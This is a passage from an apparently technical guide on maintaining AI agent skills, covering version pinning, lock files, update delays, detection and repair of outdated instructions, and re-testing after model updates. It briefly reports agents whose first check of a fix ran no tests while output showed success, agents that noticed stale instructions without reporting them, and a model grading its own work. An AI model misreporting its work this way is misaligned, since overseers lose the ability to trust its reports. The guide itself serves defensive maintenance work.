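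Some existing tools record part of this information. The documentation for agentskills-cli, a skill installer, shows a `skills-lock.json` file that uses the same format as the skills.sh installer. Each entry gives the source, the path to the skill and a SHA-256 hash of the installed folder, so an automated check can detect changes to the files. The entry has no field for the model or tool versions used in a test.

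*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* proposes a fuller record that includes each skill's resolved version and its trust score at the time of locking, plus a hash of the whole list of skills to expose later tampering. An old trust score could mislead people who read it as current, so the date matters as much as the score. Jia and colleagues likewise advise skill developers to record the versions and source repositories of anything they reuse.

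### What current tools support

Some current tools support pinning, but their defaults differ. In April, GitHub (2026) introduced the `gh skill` command, which can pin a skill to a commit or to a tag, a label such as v1.2.0 that the author attaches to a commit. If the adopter gives no version, `gh skill install` installs the latest tagged release or, if there is none, the latest commit on the repository's main branch.

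| Tool | Who can pin | What happens on update | Where the source is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gh skill` | The adopter | It skips pinned skills and asks before changing others, unless told not to | The skill's front matter |
| skills.sh installer | Its documentation lists no pin option | It moves skills to their latest versions | `skills-lock.json` |
| Claude Code plugins | The owner of the plugin catalogue | Automatic for most official catalogues, off by default for others | The catalogue |

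Pinning to a commit is safer than pinning to a tag, because whoever controls a repository can normally move a tag to different files. GitHub offers "immutable releases", which nobody can alter after publication, but authors have to switch them on. GitHub does not verify the skills themselves, and pinning a skill's folder does not prevent changes to any web page that the instructions tell the agent to read.

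`gh skill` writes the source repository, version reference and a hash of the original folder into the installed SKILL.md. This information stays with the skill when someone copies it to another project, which addresses the loss of provenance that Claude Code users complained about. Adding it changes the file, so the installed copy and the author's original have different hashes even if nobody has edited the instructions.

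According to GitHub's *gh skill update*, the update command compares the recorded hash with the current one in the author's repository. It skips pinned skills and shows a notice, so adopters who pin need another way to learn of corrections. Its `--force` option replaces locally edited files with the originals, which would undo the repair to step 1 if the author still specified `sheetread` 2.3.1.

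In Claude Code, skills can come in plugins. Anthropic turns on automatic updates by default for most of its official plugin catalogues and leaves them off for community and third-party ones. A running session keeps the plugins it has loaded, and the next session uses the new versions. The catalogue owner can pin a plugin to a commit, and Anthropic does this for every plugin in its community catalogue after automated screening. Adopters then get a newer version only when the catalogue owner moves the pin.

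Anthropic warns that if an author publishes new commits without changing the declared version, existing users keep their old copy because Claude Code treats it as current. A security fix could therefore reach only new users. If the author leaves out the version, Claude Code uses the commit as the version and treats every new commit as an update, however small.

People can have a lock file and still not maintain what it lists. Microsoft's Agent Package Manager (APM) installs skills from a list of dependencies and records what it installed in a lock file. *Early Adoption, Use, and Maintenance of the Agent Package Manager* (Lapprakobkit, Tokumasu and colleagues, 2026) examines 126 GitHub repositories that use APM. In these repositories, 83.9% of the dependency lists had three commits or fewer. Of the 31 lists with more, 87.1% gained dependencies at some point, while 51.6% had a change to a version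 or reference.

That is weak evidence of outdated pins, because the lock file can move to a newer version without an edit to the list, and APM was still new when the researchers collected their data. A clearer finding is that 61.9% of the repositories contained both APM-managed and hand-maintained files. In those projects, checking the lock file alone would miss some of the instructions agents follow.

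### Moving a pin

For a skill as risky as `invoice-archive`, the safest routine is to pin it and review each update before moving the pin:

1. Pin the skill to a commit and write the lock record.
2. Arrange to receive notice of changes. The adopter can subscribe to the repository's releases and to security advisories for the packages. Many authors never publish formal releases, so a weekly script that looks for new commits affecting the skill's folder is more dependable. For unpinned skills, `gh skill update --dry-run` lists available updates without installing them.
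3. Read the difference between the pinned version and the new one, including scripts and reference documents. ski, a small independent installer, shows this comparison before it changes any files. The four kinds of breaking change are the first things to look for. Deleted lines deserve particular attention, and there are usually few of them. Additions outnumbered removals by 586 to 221 in the changes that Gao and colleagues coded.
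4. Test the old and new versions on the same tasks, with the model and tools in current use.
5. Move the pin, reapply any local edits that are still needed, and update the lock record. Keep the previous record so that it is easy to go back.

An organisation can give a new version to a small group first. Anthropic describes how to do this with two plugin catalogues, "stable" and "latest", that point to different versions of the same plugin. The two versions must have different version numbers, or Claude Code will treat them as identical and skip the update.

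This routine is too much work for a proofreading checklist that uses no tools. A plain copy is good enough, because the adopter can read the whole text and correct it as needed. Automatic updates are reasonable when the publisher already has at least as much power over the adopter's computer as the skill would give it, for example when the company that makes the agent also maintains the skill.

The choice is harder when nobody will review updates. Pinning then protects against a bad release but leaves the adopter with a growing number of known flaws, and judging by the 79% figure, many adopters would probably never change the pin. If the skill installs packages and comes from a well-established publisher, automatic updates are probably the better choice. If the publisher is unknown and the skill has access to valuable accounts, the adopter should find someone to review the skill or stop using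 it.

### Urgent fixes and waiting periods

The five steps could take several days, which is too long when a malicious invoice can run commands on the adopter's computer. The adopter should stop using `invoice-archive` as soon as the advisory about `sheetread` appears, then change the version number in step 1 and run a short test. This repair does not require the author's version 1.3, which may contain a dozen unrelated changes. If the flaw is in one of a skill's own scripts, the adopter can often copy the author's correction to that script and leave the author's other changes for an ordinary review.

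Adopters should get the version number of the fixed release from the security advisory or the package's registry page. An attacker who has taken over a skill could describe a malicious update as an urgent security fix to get adopters to skip their usual checks.

With a waiting period, the adopter waits, say, a week before installing each new release, in the hope that someone else will discover a malicious one first. The options listed for `gh skill update` do not include such a delay, so the adopter would have to enforce it by checking release dates.

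Delaying an update helps only if other people examine the release in the meantime. That is likely for a skill with thousands of users, but some of them may be waiting too, leaving more of the work to scanners and security researchers. If a skill has five users, a week may pass without anyone looking. A delay also does not protect against changes made without a release, such as those to the external page in the Air Security experiment.

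Waiting to update prolongs exposure to flaws that the new release would fix. A week's wait would add only about 1% to the 676 days for which known flaws in newly published ClawHub skills had typically been public. But the days just after an advisory can be unusually dangerous, because attackers can learn from it how to exploit the flaw.

A sensible rule is to wait about a week before installing ordinary updates, but to skip the wait when an independent advisory confirms both the flaw and the fix. The one-week wait is a judgement, because none of these studies measured how quickly people detect malicious updates to skills. If an author announces an urgent fix that no advisory supports, both installing it and keeping the old version could be dangerous, so the adopter can suspend the skill while someone reads the change. A few days without the skill will rarely matter for a job that runs once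 a month, such as archiving invoices.

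## Finding and repairing instructions that tool changes have made wrong

Pinning `invoice-archive` keeps its text the same, but the makers of `billtool` can still rename `--month` to `--period`, and the skill that the adopter reviewed and recorded then stops working. *Repo2Skill-Evo* calls it silent staleness when a skill still loads and agents still follow it, although a new release of the software it describes has made some of its guidance wrong.

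Somebody has to find the outdated lines, preferably before an agent acts on them, and correct them without damaging the lines that are still right. Software can help with both, but it misses many outdated lines and often changes too much.

### What agents do with an outdated line

Experiments by Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, suggest that waiting for an agent to run into an outdated instruction and report it rarely works. The experiments used three outdated lines from real open-source projects: a test command, the location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. The lines came from AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, which coding agents read at the start of every session, but skills contain the same kinds of instruction. In 732 runs, agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed small bugs in these projects with the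 line left outdated, corrected or deleted.

The agents used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs. The command named a folder that had moved, so it ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had passed the output through a second program to shorten it, and the computer reported that program's success instead of the error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its own fix ran no tests.

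The agents usually recovered within a few steps and fixed the bug in nearly every run, so the results would have given a maintainer no reason to suspect the file. Of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, 21 ended with a report that mentioned the mismatch. None of the reports recommended correcting the line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The prompt asked only for a bug fix, so agents might report outdated instructions more often if the user asked them to.

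The outdated code location caused no trouble in 84 runs because none of the tasks needed it. A maintainer with little time should probably start with the commands that nearly every task uses.

Some outdated instructions never cause an error. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, one of its skill files still listed version 18 for 13 days. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes this case and recreates the problem in 40 small Python projects. In each project, the instruction file specified one convention, such as using `print` for messages, while the existing code used another. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working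 code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu largely reversed this by telling the agent, in one sentence added to the user's own instructions, to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report each disagreement. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.

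Such a sentence is easy to add, but in all 40 projects it was the file that was outdated, not the code. When a team has just agreed on a new convention, the file is right and most of the code is old. The sentence also can't help with `billtool`, because its code is not in the adopter's project. An adopter could tell the agent to compare each command with the tool's current help text, but Xu and Wu did not test this kind of instruction.

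### Searching for names that have disappeared

A simple text search can find some outdated lines without running an agent. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, used a program originally made for checking README files. It collects the names of functions, files and other code elements from an instruction file, then searches for each name in the project's current code and in the code as it stood when someone first added the file. It flags any name found only in the older code.

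The program flagged at least one name in 82 of 356 repositories (23.0%). It flagged 230 of the 18,048 references it could trace (1.3%). One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged references and judged 32 to be outdated, 12 to be false alarms and 6 to be unclear. The false alarms came from common words that had once appeared in the code by coincidence. The program also misses any name added to the instruction file in a later edit, so the 23.0% is a rough indication of how common the problem is.

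*Codified Context* (2026) describes another lightweight check. At the start of each session, a script warns the agent if source files have changed without a matching update to the documents that describe them. The script can flag documents that are still correct, since many code changes don't affect the instructions. But it may also flag a change in behaviour that leaves every name intact, which a search for missing names would miss.

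Both checks need the software's source code, so they suit skills that a project keeps for its own use. Someone who adopts `invoice-archive` may have only the finished `billtool` program, and the tax-code service runs on another company's computers, so that person has to check the skill's assumptions without seeing the source code.

### Checking only what a skill relies on

Checking every address, version number and setting that a skill mentions produces too many false alarms, because a skill can mention a value without depending on it. Suppose step 1 of a skill tells the agent to install version 2.3.1 of `sheetread`, and one of the skill's scripts contains the comment "written when `sheetread` was at 2.3.1". If PyPI removes that version, step 1 fails, but the comment is harmless.

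Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, base their monitoring program, SkillGuard, on this distinction. They treat each thing a skill relies on as an environment contract, an assumption that somebody can test. SkillGuard works in four steps:

1. It extracts mentions of the outside world from the skill. A program searches for 15 kinds of pattern, such as web addresses, version numbers and command options. A language model adds assumptions that have no fixed pattern, such as the expected format of a reply.
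2. The model labels each mention as operational, if the skill relies on it, or incidental, if it does not.
3. SkillGuard drops the incidental mentions and checks the operational ones. It compares them with a list of known changes or, if there is no list, with live sources such as package registries and web addresses.
4. It reports each contract that failed, along with the passage where it appears and the old and new values if it knows them.

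Applied to `invoice-archive`, the method would give something like this:

| Text | Role | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Install the Python package sheetread, version 2.3.1" | Operational | PyPI still offers that version |
| "written when sheetread was at 2.3.1" | Incidental | Nothing |
| `billtool export --month` | Operational | The current release accepts the option |
| `codes.example.com/v1/tax` | Operational | The address still returns tax codes in the expected format |

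None of these checks would detect a change that made `--month` select invoices by payment date, because every name and value in the skill would still be valid. The adopter could turn the skill's assumption about `--month` into a contract too, by exporting a past month whose invoices are already known and comparing the lists. This test takes longer to set up, but it checks the result the user cares about.

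Skills that operate websites also need tests that run the skill. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) keeps an agent's task the same while altering the website. These changes can affect whether the agent picks the right skill, whether it recognises what is on the page, and whether the skill's steps still work. A check of web addresses would catch only some of them.

### How much SkillGuard finds

Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on DriftBench, their collection of 880 pairs, each consisting of a skill and a possible change. In 281 pairs, the change breaks something the skill relies on. A language model proposed 174 of these changes, and the other 107 came from real package registries and changelogs. The remaining 599 pairs are controls in which nothing important changed.

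Plain automatic probes, which check values without deciding their role, had a false-positive rate of 40%. SkillGuard had no false positives in the 599 controls, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.6%. However, 49 of the controls were identical pairs and 300 changed only the formatting. The other 250 were a harder test, because a value changed but the skill did not rely on it. SkillGuard had no false positives there either, but the true rate for such cases could be as high as 1.5%.

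SkillGuard misses more than this suggests. It found 76% of the relevant changes with Qwen3.6-Plus, the best of the five language models that Fan and colleagues tried, and 24% with the worst. The breakdown by type of change for Qwen3.6-Plus covers only 42 changes, of which SkillGuard found 32. It found all eight that involved a moved address or a new version number, but only 60% to 67% of the changes to settings, data formats and login methods.

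Searching for the old value did worse, finding 30% of the changes, and a scanner that looked only at declared package versions found 11%. Running the skill found all the changes in a simulated test, but the test assumed that the tester had a complete working copy of the skill's environment.

A further trial on 49 real skills was closer to everyday use, because SkillGuard had no list of changes to work from. It flagged 12 of the 22 skills that the researchers had judged outdated beforehand, and two that they had judged current.

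The researchers later judged that both apparent false alarms were correct warnings, though they kept the original figures as their main result. One was about a redirected documentation page, which closely resembles their own example of a change that may be harmless. Even careful researchers can evidently change their minds about what a skill relies on. In a separate check of 200 mentions, human annotators gave the same label to 89.5% of those that SkillGuard labelled operational.

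An alarm from SkillGuard is therefore worth investigating, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the skill still works. An adopter who gets no alarm should still test the skill's results from time to time.

### Asking a model to audit the text

A language model can also read a whole set of instructions and look for statements that no longer match the files around them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tested this on a private repository that three AI agents edited daily. Of 47 statements known to be outdated, a single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half on average, and three audits together found 30 (64%). Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 41% and Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 26%.

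At least 93% of the findings in each audit were correct, so following them up would waste little time. Across nine runs, the audits caught 30 of the 37 outdated statements that contradicted another current file, but only two of the five that could be detected solely from the project's history. The true detection rate may be lower, because an earlier audit by a language model had already found 22 of the 47 statements.

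The models were better at finding errors planted for the test than real ones. Sonnet found 80% of the planted errors and 50% of the real ones. A vendor who tests an auditing tool only on planted errors may therefore overstate how well it works.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also tried an ordinary program that blocked any change leaving an incorrect count of skills in the documentation. The agent left an outdated count in all three runs without the program, but corrected every count in the two runs it completed with it. Checks like this are reliable but narrow. Over six weeks in the same repository, each new check stopped one kind of outdated statement, and another kind appeared within nine days. The results come from one person's repository, but the pattern is plausible for skills, since nobody can write a check for every assumption in advance.

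### How long a skill might stay correct

The number of contracts in a skill affects how often it needs checking. SkillGuard typically produced 15 to 40 contract records per skill, with a median of 22 when it used Qwen3.6-Plus. Suppose that a skill relies on all 22, that each has a 0.5% chance of failing in any month, and that they fail independently:

```
checks that must hold in a year:   22 × 12 = 264
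chance that all of them hold:      0.995^264 ≈ 0.27
```

Although each contract is very reliable, only about 27% of such skills would go a year without a broken one. About 10% would break in the first month, so someone maintaining 50 skills could expect about five to need attention in that time.

The 0.5% is an assumption chosen for illustration, not a measured rate. Fan and colleagues' finding that 22 of 49 real skills were outdated can't supply the rate without knowing when each skill was last correct. The 22 contracts are also too many for some skills, because SkillGuard's records can include incidental mentions. The answer is sensitive to all of these assumptions:

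| Assumption | Chance of a year without a failure |
|---|---|
| 22 independent contracts, 0.1% a month | 77% |
| 22 independent contracts, 0.5% a month | 27% |
| 22 independent contracts, 1% a month | 7% |
| 10 independent contracts, 0.5% a month | 55% |
| 22 contracts in four groups, each group failing together, 0.5% a month | 79% |
| 22 contracts that all fail together, 0.5% a month | 94% |

The last two rows assume that failures depend on each other, as they usually do. A major release of `billtool` might change its options, output format and login method on the same day. `invoice-archive` has four outside dependencies, so the row with four groups is probably closer to reality than the one with 22 independent contracts. When failures cluster, more skills go the whole year without breaking, but those that break need several corrections at once.

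If 30 skills in a library use `billtool`, one new release may break them all at once after months with nothing to fix. It makes sense to run the checks whenever an important tool has a new release, as well as on a regular schedule.

### Telling a model what to repair

Once a check has found a broken contract, a language model can draft the correction. Fan and colleagues gave models one attempt at repairing outdated skills. The models succeeded in 25 of 32 repairs (78%) when the prompt included the broken contract, but in 2 of 20 (10%) when they were told only that the skill was outdated.

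Much of this improvement may come from telling the model what changed. Given a plain description of the change, the model succeeded in 12 of 20 repairs (60%), and the gap between 60% and 78% could be due to chance because the samples are so small. An adopter without SkillGuard can give the model similar help by pasting the relevant release note into the prompt. The 78% also covers only the changes that SkillGuard had detected. Of all 42 changes in the breakdown, it found and repaired 25 (60%).

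Fan and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the new value appeared in the skill and the old value was gone. This check can't prove that the repaired skill works. For example, a model might correctly replace `--month` with `--period` but leave the date as `YYYY-MM` when the new option needs a start date and an end date. The repair would pass the check, but the command would still fail. The check would also reject a correct repair that included the note "`--month` no longer works".

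Some tool changes require the agent to follow a different procedure, not just substitute a new value. All three attempts to repair instructions for a changed login method failed for this reason.

### Correcting every affected line and nothing else

A major software release can make many lines in a set of skills wrong. *Repo2Skill-Evo* tested whether agents could update whole sets of skills after 105 releases of 57 software projects. For each release, two models each drafted a set of skills based on the old version, and an expert chose the better set and corrected it. The researchers then marked every line that the release had made wrong. The median set had 92 such lines, and the highest count was 375.

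In one example, version 2.3.0 of Flask, a Python framework for building websites, removed a setting called `FLASK_ENV`. The old skill mentioned this setting in a reference table and a script, but other instructions used related names such as `app.env`, which had also stopped working. Someone who searched only for `FLASK_ENV` would have left part of the skill outdated.

Each agent received the old skills and the complete list of code changes in the release. The benchmark scored its edits with three measures:

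```
G = old lines that the release made wrong
R = old lines that the agent changed or deleted

recall    = (lines in both G and R) / (lines in G)
precision = (lines in both G and R) / (lines in R)
F1        = 2 × (lines in both G and R) / (lines in G + lines in R)
```

Suppose a release makes 10 lines wrong and an agent changes eight lines, including six of the 10. Its recall is 6/10, or 60%, because it missed four outdated lines. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, because it changed two lines that were still correct. Its F1 score is 12/18, or 67%.

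The six agents had average F1 scores between 29.9% and 69.7%:

| Model | F1 | Runs that reached every affected file | Changed lines that were not outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 75.9% | 24.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 78.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 69.2% | 44.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 47.0% | 25.7% | 28.6% |
| Doubao Seed2-pro | 39.8% | 10.5% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 29.9% | 9.5% | 22.7% |

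The three weakest agents mostly failed because they missed files. MiniMax-M2.5 reached every affected file in fewer than one run in ten and corrected only 22.6% of the outdated lines. This was partly because it used up its limit of 50 turns in 68.6% of its runs. An adopter who allows more turns might get a more complete repair.

GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem. It changed or deleted 74.6% of the outdated lines, more than any other agent, but on average it changed 2.84 old lines for every line that was outdated. Some of the extra edits may have been harmless, but a reviewer would have to read them all to find out.

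To see how much the missed files mattered, the researchers told the agents which skill files were affected in 20 of the hardest releases. The average F1 score rose from 32.8% to 45.0%, and the weakest agents generally gained the most. The agents still had to work out which lines in those files were wrong, and even the best agent reached only 62.3%.

The benchmark includes only releases that had made some part of a skill outdated, so the results don't show how often an ordinary release does so. The 92-line median is probably high for short skills, because these sets were written to describe whole software projects in detail.

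The researchers did not run the repaired skills on tasks. The F1 score depends only on which old lines the agent changed, so an agent that replaced one wrong option with another would get full credit. Two language models separately judged the finished text and gave the best agent 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10, but the higher score came from Claude Opus 4.6 judging its own work. With each model, the agent also produced a skill set with an invalid structure in 7 to 26 of 315 runs, an error that a simple format check could catch.

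### Evidence from newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since *Repo2Skill-Evo*, and these would probably score higher. The later studies of skill maintenance test different tasks, so they can't show how much higher, but they help explain why a small correction is safer than a complete rewrite.

In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, to find and fix problems in expert-written skills without test results or other feedback. Agents used the rewritten skills on SkillsBench, a set of 87 practical tasks. The first rewrite lowered the share of tasks the agents completed by 7.1 percentage points on average, and 30 successive rewrites lowered it by 14.6.

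The rewrites tended to remove the most valuable information. To identify what each model already knew, Guo and colleagues had it write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. After 30 rewrites, the expert's skill retained 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of the model's own skills, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. Restoring the lost items that appeared in none of the model's skills recovered most of the lost performance on SkillsBench. Similarly, a rewrite of `invoice-archive` might keep an instruction to check the output but lose a note that one supplier puts the day before the month in dates.

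These models had no release note to work from, so the experiment doesn't measure the damage from a targeted repair. But its results are a good reason not to give a model an old skill and ask it to "bring this up to date".

Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Under Change*, used Qwen3.7-Plus to compare small edits with complete rewrites over four sequences of 16 updates. A system that made small edits, checked them and could restore an earlier version had the correct contents after every one of the 64 updates. Complete rewrites gave the correct contents after 56 of them.

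All eight failures came from a single mistake that stayed in the skill for eight consecutive steps. The mistake also got into a backup, so restoring the backup brought it back. Yuan and colleagues used small controlled examples, and the better system differed from the other in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of smaller edits. It still shows why somebody should test a repair before saving it as a backup.

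A stricter format for edits may also help. In another test by Yuan and colleagues, one group of edits had to state the kind of requirement, the original text and its replacement. With Qwen3.7-Plus, 63 of 64 versions passed the first check, compared with 44 when the edits had a looser format. The gain was smaller with GLM-5.2, from 49 to 55, and automatic repairs brought both formats to 64. A strict format is still worth using because it makes edits easier for a person to review.

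*Skill Dreaming* (2026) takes a similar approach to skills kept within a software project. It updates them using pull requests (proposed changes to the project's code) and tracks which skills are outdated or have been replaced. In its tests, this worked better than only adding new skills or rewriting every relevant one.

### A repair routine

In the following routine, software finds likely problems and drafts corrections, but a person makes the decision. The routine assumes the adopter already has a pinned copy of the skill and a lock record.

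1. Start with the skill's dependency inventory and include command options such as `--month`. Add at least one test of the result, such as exporting a past month whose invoices are known.

2. Run the checks every month and whenever an important tool has a new release. If a failure could lead to lost files or wrong payments, stop using the skill until someone has investigated it.

3. Confirm the change in the tool's own documentation or help text. An alarm may concern an incidental mention, and an error message may be due to a temporary fault. If the tool has not changed, the cause may be a new model, which needs a different kind of test.

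4. Find every affected passage. Search the whole folder, including scripts, examples and reference documents, for both the old value and related names. Other skills may rely on the same tool, so search those as well.

5. Ask for the smallest edit that fixes the problem. Give the model the release note, the affected files and the failed check, and ask it to show each original line beside its replacement. Tell it to leave all other lines alone. For a one-word correction, it is quicker to make the edit by hand.

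6. Test the repaired skill on tasks that the change affected and on some that it did not. Yuan and colleagues call these affected and protected tasks, and accept an update only if both kinds succeed. In `invoice-archive`, the export should now produce the right invoices, and the agent should still ask before deleting an original. If any result is unclear, keep the earlier version on file and the skill out of use, since the earlier version is still broken.

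7. Have a person compare the two versions, as for an author's update, and connect every changed line to the new release. Passing tests can't replace this, because they cover only the situations that someone thought to include. Fan and colleagues particularly recommend review for changes to login methods, data formats and settings that depend on one another.

8. Update the lock record, and keep the last working version along with the version of the tool it needs.

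The reviewer should judge the edit and its test results, not the model's description of them, which can be as unreliable as the commit messages about security.

Correcting an outdated line is usually better than deleting it. When Mehtiyev and colleagues deleted the outdated procedure, agents still guessed the old folder from the structure of the code in 20 of 80 runs. They never used the old folder when the line gave the new location. Deletion makes more sense if the tool has dropped the feature, but the skill may then need a sentence saying what to do instead.

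The adopter should also send the correction to the skill's author, with the tool's version and the test that failed. Other people who installed `invoice-archive` probably have the same broken command, and their agents may be working around it without telling them.

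## Re-testing skills and prompts after a model change

An agent can start making mistakes with the `invoice-archive` skill even though `billtool`, the tax-code service and the skill's text have not changed. If the cause is a new model, searching the skill for outdated lines will find nothing. The adopter has to run the skill on the new model and compare the results with the old ones.

### Why the same text gives different results

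Every skill leaves some things out, and the model fills the gaps with its own defaults. For example, the `invoice-archive` skill doesn't specify how to sort the spreadsheet. If the old model sorted it by date and the new one sorts by supplier, both have followed the skill, but a bookkeeper who copies the last ten rows every month will copy the wrong ones.

Models can also interpret a vague instruction differently. Step 4 tells the agent to correct dates. One model might fix only impossible dates, such as 31 April, while its successor also reformats all the valid ones.

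An instruction that helped the old model can hinder the new one. Suppose the author added "Process ten invoices at a time" because the old model lost track of long lists. A new model that could handle the whole month's invoices at once would still split them up, and might miss duplicates in different batches.

*SkillDuet* (2026) measured how the value of a fixed set of skills declined as researchers trained the model using them. The skills came from the model's early attempts at ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They raised its success rate by an average of 27.0 percentage points over the first 50 training steps and 9.6 points over the next 50, but lowered it by 2.0 points over the last 50. The training used the same tasks that the skills covered, so an ordinary model release would probably change a skill's value less sharply. *Before the Next Rollout* (2026) also finds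 that an unchanged skill's usefulness shifts when its model is updated, and warns that earlier test results may no longer apply.

### What model updates have done to prompts

Prompt writers had this problem before skills existed. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment that tested five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, released over 18 months, with four prompts for detecting toxic comments. The experiment treated each pairing of an older model with a newer one as a possible update, which gave ten updates, and used two sets of comments. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the 80 combinations of prompt, update and comment set.

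The ten updates overlap, so 58.8% is not the chance that a given release will harm a prompt. Accuracy was also poorly suited to one of the two sets, because 959 of its 1,000 comments were non-toxic. A program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, higher than any of the models. But Ma and colleagues saw similar results with F1 scores, which such a program could not have inflated.

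The experiment also showed that the best prompt for one model may not be the best for the next. On that set, a prompt with a detailed definition of toxicity scored 92.8% with the June 2023 model, well ahead of the other three. With the September model it scored 73.3%, while a short prompt with two examples scored 82.0%.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, compiled 60 requirements for three tasks, including giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task. The models often met the unstated requirements anyway, and in 41.1% of cases they did so at least 98% of the time. A prompt can therefore pass its tests because of default model behavior that isn't specified in the prompt.

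Across updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of requirements not stated in the prompt, almost twice the share for stated requirements. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim. Both versions had the same product name, so many users would not have known that the model had changed.

Yang and colleagues found that performance could fall by 19% as they added more requirements to a prompt. Current models can probably follow longer lists, but it is still better to state the requirements that would cause serious problems if missed, and test some of the others, than to write everything down. For `invoice-archive`, the sort order is worth stating if somebody depends on it.

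### Negative flips

An average score can hide changes in individual test results. A negative flip is a test case that the old model passed and the new model fails, and a positive flip is the reverse. If ten cases flip in each direction, the average stays the same although twenty results have changed. Ma and colleagues found at least one negative flip in 87.9% of the updates that improved a prompt's overall accuracy.

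More recent models still produce them. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3. They used the same two prompts for every version and compared the models' grades with human grades. One prompt asked for a grade directly. The other had the model check the passage against a list of questions, and the researchers' program calculated the grade from the results.

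The same update could help one prompt and ruin the other:

| Exact agreement with human grades | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, 2019 queries | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Direct prompt, 2020 queries | 60.3% | 38.7% |
| Question-based prompt, 2019 queries | 39.0% | 45.1% |
| Question-based prompt, 2020 queries | 50.4% | 51.4% |

Yu and colleagues report a 28.0% loss with the direct prompt and describe it as a share of the judgements that the older model got right. It must instead be a share of all judgements, because losing 28% of a score of about 60% would lower it by only 17 points, and agreement fell by more than 20. The newer model therefore got wrong about half of the judgements that the older model got right.

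Small updates tended to cause smaller losses. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the loss with the direct prompt was 2.3%. But a model that was better on average could still make new errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1, yet it got 5.7% of the judgements wrong where 3.1 had been right.

Relevance grading is a narrow task, and some of these flips were between neighbouring grades on which people might disagree. But in the GPT case, the average error on the 2019 queries also grew from 0.56 to 0.82 of a grade, so flips between neighbouring grades do not fully explain the collapse.

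Adopters could save a lot of work if they could predict which cases will flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this with six updates of small open models on six benchmarks. They tested several warning signs, including low confidence in the new model's answer and large differences between the two models' probabilities for the same text. No sign worked best for every task or every update.

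The new model's confidence predicted negative flips best on multiple-choice questions. On the larger of two such benchmarks, among questions the old model had answered correctly, it ranked a randomly chosen negative flip (a question the new model got wrong) as riskier than a randomly chosen unflipped case 82% to 85% of the time. However, a user would not normally know which questions the old model had answered correctly. Across all questions, the figure dropped to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Signs like this also require access to a model's internal values, which commercial services generally do not provide.

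Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repaired some negative flips but lost some of the new model's correct answers, and there was a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they discuss. For now, the practical way to find negative flips is to run the cases on both models.

### How much notice providers give

An adopter can only test before a change if they know that it is coming. Providers offer models under two kinds of name. A snapshot name refers to one fixed version of a model, while an alias refers to whichever version the provider currently recommends. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models:

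| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that users can pin | 5 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A way to confirm that the model in use is the one in the safety report | 0 |

One researcher did the scoring and a second audited the evidence, so a few entries could be wrong. In general, companies announce new models reliably but describe changes to existing ones much less often.

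The model behind an alias can change a great deal while the name stays the same. DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Google tells its cloud customers that its auto-updated alias "always points to the latest stable model", and Anthropic warns in its documentation that its aliases "update over time". Adopters who want to choose when to switch should use a snapshot name wherever there is one.

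A snapshot name identifies only the model, so the provider can still change the safety filters or other software around it. People who paste a prompt template into a chatbot have even less control, because none of the seven companies with a chatbot disclosed which snapshot their chatbot was using. These users can only repeat a few test cases from time to time.

A model's retirement date depends on who runs it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Cohere withdrew one of its models in September 2025, but Bedrock kept serving it until August 2026. The skill's lock record should include the model's name and its retirement date on the service the agent calls.

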